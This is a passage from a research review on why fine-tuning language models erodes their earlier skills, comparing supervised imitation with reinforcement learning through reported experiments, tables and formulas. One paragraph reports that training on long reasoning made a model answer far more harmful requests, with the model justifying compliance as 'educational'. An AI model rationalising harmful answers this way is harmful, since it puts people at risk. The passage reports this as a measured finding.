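The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state $h_i$, and a second layer reads the answer from it. Because the keys overlap, training on new facts also moves the hidden state $h_a$ of every old fact:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

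Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. Early in training, the model gives too little probability to B's half of the answers for all the new facts. The common shift corrects this error for the new people, but it also makes the model give too much probability to B's half for the people in A.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. If $s$ is the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the size of the individual part and $d$ the number of dimensions, then approximately

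$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The two margins, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$, measure how strongly the shared and the individual parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned each person individually, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive, the shift interferes, and training reverses it, although the small model never recovered without normalisation.

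The slow decline afterwards has a different cause. Each old fact also moves a little in its own direction, towards the answers of new facts with similar keys, and these movements add up. When Palit and colleagues blocked the common shift throughout the small model's training, the collapse disappeared, but final recall was no better (45% with the block, 51% without). Preventing a temporary loss may therefore not reduce permanent loss.

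They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of 422 known facts. One set of runs taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and another about the manufacturers of real products. The new answers never began with the same token as the answer to an old fact. At intervals the researchers also tested an edited copy, from which they had removed the single strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. In percentages of facts recalled:

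| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts, edited | New facts | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, so Palit and colleagues tested, for the products, whether it only returned the model to an earlier stage of training. When the model recalled 34% of the new facts during ordinary training, it recalled 73% of the old ones. An edited model with the same new-fact recall recalled 88% of the old ones.

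With the invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered without the edit as training went on. With the real products, recall kept falling, even though the edit shows that much of the knowledge was only hidden. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. If so, a score that fails to recover with more training doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased.

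These results support the old idea of interference, but they divide it into a reversible shift common to all old facts and a lasting change specific to each. They also cast doubt on some measures of damage. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes to identify true forgetting by how far the average internal activity on the old task has moved. But in Palit and colleagues' experiments, that average had moved furthest when the facts were only hidden. This may also be why the shifts Huan and colleagues measured in the centre of each layer's activity matched the damage so poorly.

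The experiments cover recall of facts, not skills such as programming, and include only one pretrained language model. They also keep old and new answers strictly separate. In most fine-tuning data the answers overlap more, which should make the common shift weaker.

### The dip in reasoning training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained for longer than many earlier studies and found that programming and instruction following can also decline and then recover. They used SFT to train Qwen3-14B-Base, the same pretrained model as in Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B.

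After one epoch, the MATH500 score rose from 77.8 to 90.5, but IFEval fell from 64.2 to 54.3. This only partly reproduces the losses that Huan and colleagues reported, since LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 42.2. LiveCodeBench fell, to 34.4, only when Ren and colleagues used a learning rate (which controls the size of each update) one fifth as large. IFEval then fell much further, to 40.5. The smaller updates did more damage here, probably because they left the model in an earlier and worse phase of the same process.

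With eight epochs at the larger rate, the model finished at 68.9 on IFEval and 55.1 on LiveCodeBench, both above the original. Averages over three runs show the course of the dip, with the length of the answers in tokens:

| Step | Epochs | IFEval | Answer length | LiveCodeBench | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64.2 | 3,700 | 37.5 | 800 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 35.6 | 28,300 | 15.5 | 14,700 |
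| 40 | 0.5 | 45.4 | 14,000 | 38.6 | 21,400 |
| 80 | 1 | 58.2 | 8,900 | 42.0 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 2 | 61.7 | 6,900 | 48.2 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 4 | 65.9 | 4,200 | 53.3 | 13,400 |
| 640 | 8 | 68.4 | 3,800 | 54.5 | 12,600 |

The recovery from the low point is far too large to be noise, although the final gain of about four points on IFEval may partly be noise. At step 20, the average IFEval answer was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many answers probably never finished. The model had started to produce long reasoning before it had learned to bring it to a conclusion. But on LiveCodeBench, the longest answers came at step 40, when the score had already returned to its original level, so length alone doesn't explain the dip.

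The number of updates doesn't fully explain the results either. In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues trained two models for 640 updates each, with the same small batch size. One model saw 2,500 problems eight times, and the other saw 20,000 problems once. The model trained on repeated problems scored higher on IFEval (63.4 against 59.8) and LiveCodeBench (51.7 against 45.4).

Any comparison between RL and a short run of imitation may therefore overstate the lasting damage from imitation. But training length can't explain all of Huan and colleagues' result. Ren and colleagues removed the thinking passage before scoring IFEval, which may explain some of the difference between their ten-point loss after one epoch and the earlier 27-point loss. They also started from pretrained models, so they didn't test whether a model with extensive instruction training would regain what it loses.

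The dip is hard to explain if distance from the original model determines the damage. After eight epochs, the model's programming answers were still about sixteen times as long as the original's, so its behaviour had clearly not reverted, yet its score had risen 17 points. However, Ren and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, so this is not a direct test of drift.

Some models did not fully recover. Granite-4.1-8B-Base improved from 7.8 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ended slightly below its original scores on both tests and still wrote programming answers of nearly 29,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model also recovered little when it was trained on poor solutions.

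### Losses that more training did not repair

Ren and colleagues also looked for the point at which more training becomes harmful. They trained the same model for 16 epochs, twice as long as before, with three learning-rate schedules. These are the scores at the end:

| Schedule | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Usual rate, gradually reduced | 95.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
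| Usual rate, held constant | 94.9 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Double rate, held constant | 90.7 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.5 |

Longer training alone did not cause a broad decline when the learning rate gradually fell. With a constant, doubled learning rate, the model dipped as usual, recovered to 51.3 on LiveCodeBench and 63.9 on IFEval by step 320, and then got worse at almost everything, including competition mathematics. This is evidence that the size and number of updates can damage skills even when the objective and data stay the same.

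The answers also grew longer again during this decline, but not at every checkpoint, which helps separate losses caused by long answers from other losses. At step 960, programming answers averaged 26,300 tokens and science answers on GPQA 23,700. By step 1,120, both were shorter than at step 320. The GPQA score recovered from 42.3 to 57.2, close to its earlier 58.1, but LiveCodeBench stayed at 34.8, far below its earlier 51.3. The loss in science was therefore mostly temporary, while the loss in programming had some cause other than long answers. Ren and colleagues did not try to recover the programming skill by retraining on code, so it may have been either hidden or erased.

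Safety got worse even on the schedule that restored the other skills. Ren and colleagues tested the models on 300 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The original model gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of them, and the model trained on long reasoning for eight epochs did so for 53.7%. Training on the same solutions without the thinking passages raised the figure only to 23.3%, so the mathematics itself was not the main cause. After training on the long solutions, models often justified answering, for example by concluding that a request was for educational purposes. A simple search for such phrases flagged 67.3% of their responses, compared with 6.3% for the original model.

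More training on mathematics did not repair this loss, so it was not just a short dip, but the skill may still be there but hidden. Zheng and colleagues restored refusals in a different model with ten examples. Running the same test on these reasoning models would show whether they can still recognise and refuse harmful requests.

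## Does drift from the original model predict the damage?

When models learn the same task, those that drift further from the original usually lose more of their other skills. The relation is much weaker across different tasks, and attempts to reduce the damage by limiting drift have had mixed results.

### The proposed law

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that off-target loss follows the quantity

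$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the new task. The surprising part is the choice of prompts. Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's answers on old tasks, but a language model has far too many old tasks to check. If the law holds, a developer can estimate the damage from the new task alone, while training is still under way.

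Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics questions, chemistry questions, and requests that require the right calls to software tools. RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The mathematics data had final answers but no worked solutions for SFT to imitate, so the researchers sampled up to 16 attempts per question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that was correct. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry solutions. As the models improved at the new task, RL left their scores on unrelated skills almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss in unrelated skills.

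In the fourth task, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. The old skill was opening and closing drawers. SFT trained the model to imitate successful runs by another robot model, while RL rewarded it for lifting the can. The model again kept more of the old skill with RL than with SFT.

### ParityMNIST

Running RL on a language model to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version of the problem. It uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, but the network only has to name a digit with the same parity as the one shown. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Most language tasks also have many correct answers, and a model can solve them while staying close to its original behavior or moving far from it.

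The old skill is FashionMNIST, which requires the network to recognise types of clothing. The network has three layers and ten outputs, and its input consists of the pixels plus one number that identifies the task. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on 500 images from each set, choosing each digit's label at random from those with the right parity. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, in five ways:

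- GRPO, with a reward for the right parity
- GRPO with a KL penalty
- SFT with the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one
- SFT with labels drawn at random from 0 and 4 for even digits, and from 1 and 5 for odd ones
- SFT with "oracle" labels, which stay as close as possible to the original network's own answers

The researchers trained each method with 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs, which gave about 500 networks per method, counting checkpoints from the middle of training. When they plotted the loss on clothing against the drift on digits, SFT and RL fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit to drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two arbitrary labellings also fell on this curve, although they had different trade-offs between old and new accuracy. This agreement across methods is better evidence than a correlation within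 one method, because longer training tends to increase both drift and damage even if neither causes the other.

In the language models, the same kind of fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noisy estimates of drift and accuracy, and they note that the errors average zero. But a least-squares curve with a constant term always leaves errors that average zero, so the zero average is not evidence of where the errors come from. Some of the unexplained 29% of the variance could come from real differences between tasks or methods.

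### Rival predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested other measures of change in the toy:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared (L2) distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
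| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Fisher weighting gives a weight more importance if the network's outputs on the old task are sensitive to that weight. Even with this weighting, some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes.

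The two orders of KL divergence differ by only 0.03, so the toy experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other. KL divergence's advantage over weight and activation changes is much larger, but this ranking comes from a small network and may not hold for language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also examined whether RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They traced the apparent sparsity of its updates to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small changes. A more precise format removed the sparsity without changing the models' performance.

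Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) later proposed, in *TMS*, measuring the model's distance from the training answers instead of from the original model. They estimate this distance by the model's average loss on held-out reference solutions, and they argue that forgetting sets in as the loss rises. Their own results fit this poorly, because about two thirds of the damage came while the loss was falling. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics by SFT, the held-out loss fell from 1.88 to 0.44 in the first 1,000 steps, yet the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 66.9% to 52.3%. By step 5,000 the loss had risen to 0.98 and the score had fallen to 45.2%.

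### Two tests of cause

A good predictor need not be a cause. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed the answers that SFT imitates.

The first used the oracle labels. For an even digit, these keep the original network's relative probabilities for the even answers and drop the odd ones. If the network gave 4 twice the probability of 8, the labels contain 4 twice as often as 8. SFT on these labels preserved more of the old skill than RL did at the same accuracy, and it had the best trade-off between accuracy and the old skill of all the methods. So imitation is not damaging in itself, at least in the toy experiment.

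*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which adopts the drift law as an assumption, contains a formula that helps explain why the choice among correct answers matters. Let $z$ be the original model's probability of giving a correct answer and $\alpha$ the tuned model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta) = z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha} + z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+\|\pi_\theta^+) + (1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^-\|\pi_\theta^-)$$

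where $\pi^+$ covers only the correct answers and $\pi^-$ only the wrong ones, each rescaled to add up to one. The first two terms are the unavoidable price of being right more often. The last two are zero if the tuned model keeps the original's preferences within each group.

Suppose the original network gives the five even digits a probability of 0.1 each, and training raises their total from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tuned network still spreads that total evenly among them, the drift is 0.51 nats. If it puts 96% of the 0.9 on the digit 0 and divides the rest evenly among the other four, the drift is 1.55 nats, with the same accuracy. SFT that labels every even digit as 0 pushes the network towards the second outcome.

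(The formula also exposes a small slip. Shenfeld and colleagues define the oracle as the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest divergence, original model first. At $\alpha = 1$ that divergence is infinite, because the original network gives every wrong digit some probability. The labels described above are the limit as accuracy approaches 100%, and the exact minimum when the order is reversed.)

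In the second experiment, a network trained by RL labelled the images, and another network learned from its labels by SFT. The SFT network matched the RL network on both digits and clothing, within noise. This suggests that the damage depends on the answers a model ends up giving rather than on whether it learned them through RL or SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran this second experiment only in a toy setting. Chen and colleagues ran a similar one in language models, applying SFT to answers sampled during GRPO training. The resulting models gained slightly less on the target task than those trained with GRPO, and lost only slightly more on other tasks. However, the answers came from successive versions of the model during training, so the experiment did not test SFT on the finished model's answers.

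Neither experiment isolates drift. The model also gives higher probability to labels close to its own answers, which may well make the weight updates smaller or less disruptive. Drift could therefore cause the damage or be a sign of something else that does. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the individual training steps that most changed the answers on digits tended to push the weights in a direction that worsened performance on clothing. This shows how the harm could spread from one task to the other, but it is again a correlation. They acknowledge that they do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the closest fully correct model, but this addresses only why RL drifts less.

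### Drift on old prompts

Mathematically, a model's answers to new prompts need not indicate anything about its answers to old ones. The toy network could keep its two tasks separate, since its input includes a number that identifies the task, but it still forgets, presumably because both tasks use the same weights.

Drift on the old prompts does have a provable link to damage. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, consider an old task whose scores span a range of at most $B$ and whose answers have at most $H$ tokens. If $\eta$ is the average score on that task, then

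$$|\eta(\pi_0) - \eta(\pi_\theta)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token, with the original model as the first argument, measured on the original model's replies to the old prompts. Khan and colleagues also bound how much a model's score on a test can change, using the model's drift on that test's prompts.

Such a bound gives only an upper limit on the damage, and that limit is usually high. The product $H\bar{D}$ is the divergence over the whole answer. For scores between 0 and 1, it must stay below 0.005 nats to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, and above 2 nats the bound guarantees nothing. A model can also drift far without scoring lower, for example by wording its correct answers differently.

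Luo and colleagues argue that drift on new prompts can stand in for drift on old ones only when the tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence. With GRPO, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 59.3% on the tasks right after learning each one and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty reduced the average drop from 10.9 to 6.5 points in this model, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across their three model sizes.

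### Results that fit the law less well

Chen and colleagues tested the law in an appendix, using two small models and three training tasks. The third task, Countdown, asks for an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with SFT on two sources of correct answers: the original model itself, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They estimated the drift, original model first, from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell gives the drift, followed by the off-target loss in points:

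| Model and task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
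| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO had both the least drift and the least damage, as the law predicts. Between the two versions of SFT, the prediction failed in four of six rows, where the version that drifted further had less damage. The overall correlation between drift and damage was 0.52.

Drift most clearly fails to predict damage when different tasks are compared. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model by 70.6 and did no damage, while the Qwen model moved by only 3.0 under SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. The unit may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues seem to have summed the divergence over all the tokens of an answer, since some values are in the hundreds, and a sum would show more drift for tasks with long answers. Answer length less easily explains the reversals within a row. Some of those are small enough to be noise,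 but the Qwen model's ten-point difference on Countdown probably is not.

A second test involved learning from documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained instruction-tuned models on either invented news stories or biomedical texts, using several variants of fine-tuning. They then correlated the drift per token on the training domain with the losses on IFEval and on hard mathematics problems:

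| Model | Training documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

These results neither confirm nor refute the law, despite the negative correlations, because each correlation is based on only six tuned models. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The biomedical texts also did less damage in general, which left less variation for drift to predict.

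A single measure of drift cannot predict which skills will suffer. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, the Qwen model lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 on IFEval, but less than two on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that their RL model drifted further than their SFT model but retained more of its old skills, the opposite of what the law would suggest. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and chemistry questions, much like Shenfeld and colleagues, and attribute the better retention to RL preserving more of the model's internal circuits. But they measured drift on the old tasks, not the new one, so the finding does not test the law directly. It is also consistent with the bound by Luo and colleagues, which allows large drift without damage.

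The study's RL model also started from the SFT model instead of the original. Its drift therefore includes whatever remained of SFT's changes, and its better retention may mean that RL restored skills that SFT had suppressed. The study covers one model and gives no figures for the drift, so the size of the discrepancy is hard to judge.

### Limiting drift directly

If drift causes the damage, then reducing it should help even when the training data stay the same. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, tried this with a method they call Anchored Learning. They first train a model by ordinary SFT and freeze it. They then return to the original model and move it towards the frozen one in rounds. In each round $t$ they construct an intermediate target, the anchor, and train the current model $\pi_t$ to match it:

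$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. The anchor stays close to the current model, since $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\|\pi_t) \le \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\|\pi_t)$. By default, Wang and colleagues average the logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) instead of the probabilities, and use five rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$.

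They applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems, and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The "other" columns average six tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic:

| Method | iGSM | Other | MedCalc | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.4 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| SFT | 100.0 | 1.7 | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 60.6 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
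| SFT, one tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 |

Anchored Learning prevented nearly all of the collapse, but so did lowering the learning rate. Anchoring added only three or four points beyond what the lower learning rate achieved, so the comparison with ordinary SFT makes the benefit of anchoring look much larger than it is.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that the final amount of drift determines the damage. If the model matched every anchor exactly, five rounds would carry it 31/32 of the way to the SFT model, which had lost almost all of its skills. Yet it kept most of them. Either it stopped well short of the anchors, or the damage depends on the path taken during training as well as the final drift. Wang and colleagues report scores but not the KL divergence of the finished models from the original,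 so their experiments can't separate these possibilities.

The KL penalty also did not work as a simple causal account would predict. It measured divergence on the new task's data, with the tuned model as the first argument. It left the model worse at the new task than the lower learning rate did, and far worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict within the loss, where one part pulls the model towards the new answers and the other pulls it back to its old ones. They used only one penalty strength in these comparisons, so a better setting may exist.

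Penalties have worked better in other experiments, though not reliably. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to fine-tuning on the news stories, the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 23.9 to 36.2, close to the original 37.2, but its score on questions about the news fell by seven points. The same penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score only from 24.5 to 27.6, well below the original 49.9, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on IFEval with the penalty than without it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting during LoRA training, with some loss of learning, and even a weak penalty substantially reduced forgetting.

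Luo and colleagues measured both drift and damage while testing a method to prevent forgetting. The method identifies the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and discourages further changes to them. After all five tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 67.3% with this method and 55.9% with GSPO, a similar RL algorithm without the protection. The protected model also drifted much less on the old prompts. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. The choice of weights clearly mattered, so the smaller drift may have been a by-product of protecting the parts of the network needed for the old tasks.

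## Why does reinforcement learning usually do less damage than imitation?

The best-supported explanation is that RL trains a model on its own answers and keeps sampling new ones as the model changes. Unlike imitation, RL also often includes a KL penalty, usually weights each answer by an advantage, and can learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. When researchers removed these other features one at a time, most of the protection remained. It is less clear why training on a model's own answers does less harm, and the existing theories depend on strong assumptions.

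### How large the gap is

Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run had one target task (IFEval, MMLU or Countdown) with 10,000 to 13,000 training prompts. For SFT, they kept only the correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They averaged the off-target loss over the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests.

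These are the results for the two larger models. Each cell shows the target gain and then the off-target loss, both in points. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that weights each answer by its raw reward instead of an advantage.

| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
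| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

When trained on MMLU, the Llama model gained 11.1 points with SFT but lost 38.5 elsewhere. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing elsewhere. Both models also gained more on Countdown with GRPO than with SFT, so learning less can't explain why GRPO did less damage in these three cases. The IFEval comparison is less even because SFT produced a gain about seven points larger.

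The experiment also seems to avoid a weakness in Huan and colleagues' experiment, which used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate for each model, rather than separate rates for SFT and RL. They also tried a lower rate for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced the damage, but the model did not reach the same target accuracy, even with ten epochs instead of two.

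SFT also made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and to zero after SFT on Countdown. It was 41.2% after RL on MMLU and 42.0% after RL on Countdown. The zero probably means that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies, which may be a change in its default behavior more than a loss of ability.

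### Removing one feature of RL at a time

The KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason RL does less damage. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without it and found similar trade-offs between gains on the new task and losses on old ones, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language-model experiments, and RL still preserved old skills.

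*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that the KL penalty is not the main source of RL's protection, though it can matter for particular skills. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, learned seven tasks in sequence and finished with an average accuracy of 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it. But training without the penalty was unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The model trained without the penalty also got worse at POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2, compared with 86.6 for the original model and 88.5 for the model trained with the penalty.

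The advantage term may also explain why reinforcement learning does less damage. Under REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers have no effect on the update, so the method amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just written. In the table, it did almost no damage on MMLU or Countdown. This is limited evidence that the advantage is unnecessary, because REINFORCE often learned little. With the Llama model on Countdown, it gained 7.5 points, while GRPO gained 60.4. The Qwen result on Countdown is more convincing, because REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing, while SFT lost 29.2 points. With the Llama model on IFEval, however, REINFORCE and GRPO had nearly equal gains, but REINFORCE lost more than twice as much, so the advantage may reduce damage somewhat.

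Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the answers from the use of wrong answers, by comparing four objectives:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is the method just described. SimPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, much as DPO does, but without comparing them to the original model. In the version used here, its loss is

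$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - 1\big)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is a correct answer from the SFT data and $y_r$ is a wrong answer from an external model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with each objective. 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO did about as much damage as SFT. At the same chemistry accuracy, the model also drifted less with GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, which trained it on its own answers. The comparison between SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE is the most informative, because both raise the probability of correct answers and differ mainly in where those answers come from. SimPO is a less direct test of learning from mistakes, because the mistakes came from another model. The experiment also covers only one model and one task.

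When the model writes its answers also matters. In Chen and colleagues' drift measurements, SFT was still harmful when the original model had written all the answers before training began. When they instead had the model write new correct answers at the start of each epoch, the two Qwen models matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. GRPO, which samples new answers at every step, still prevented damage most reliably.

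The original model wrote the answers itself, so they were familiar to it when training began. This result is therefore a problem for the simple idea that imitation does harm because its text is unfamiliar to the model. The two schedules use the same kind of data in the first epoch, so the difference presumably arises later, when one run repeats its old answers and the other replaces them. Repetition may keep pushing the model towards the exact wording of the old answers even after it has learned the task.

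### The case for reward variance

Lai and colleagues have a different explanation. Their seven tasks included questions about science diagrams, text in photographs and medical images. They compared SFT with three RL algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward. ReMax uses the reward of the model's single most likely answer, RLOO uses the average reward of the other sampled answers, and GRPO uses the average reward of the whole group. They measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best score during the training sequence. For MMLU-Pro, they used prompts that asked the model to reason before answering.

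| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 35.4 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |

The comparison is not quite even, because the SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate and SFT learned some tasks much better. On the medical images, for example, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO reached 41.3%.

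To explain the gap, Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g$. The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's answers on old tasks are to each direction of change in the weights, so an update is risky if it is large in sensitive directions. Under technical assumptions, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\right] = \mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot \mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E}$$

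where $r$ is the reward and $\mathcal{E}$ is an error term that is small when the model is already fairly accurate. For rewards of 0 and 1, a model that is right with probability $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter. At 90% accuracy it is 0.09, so an RL update would have about a tenth of the risk of an SFT update.

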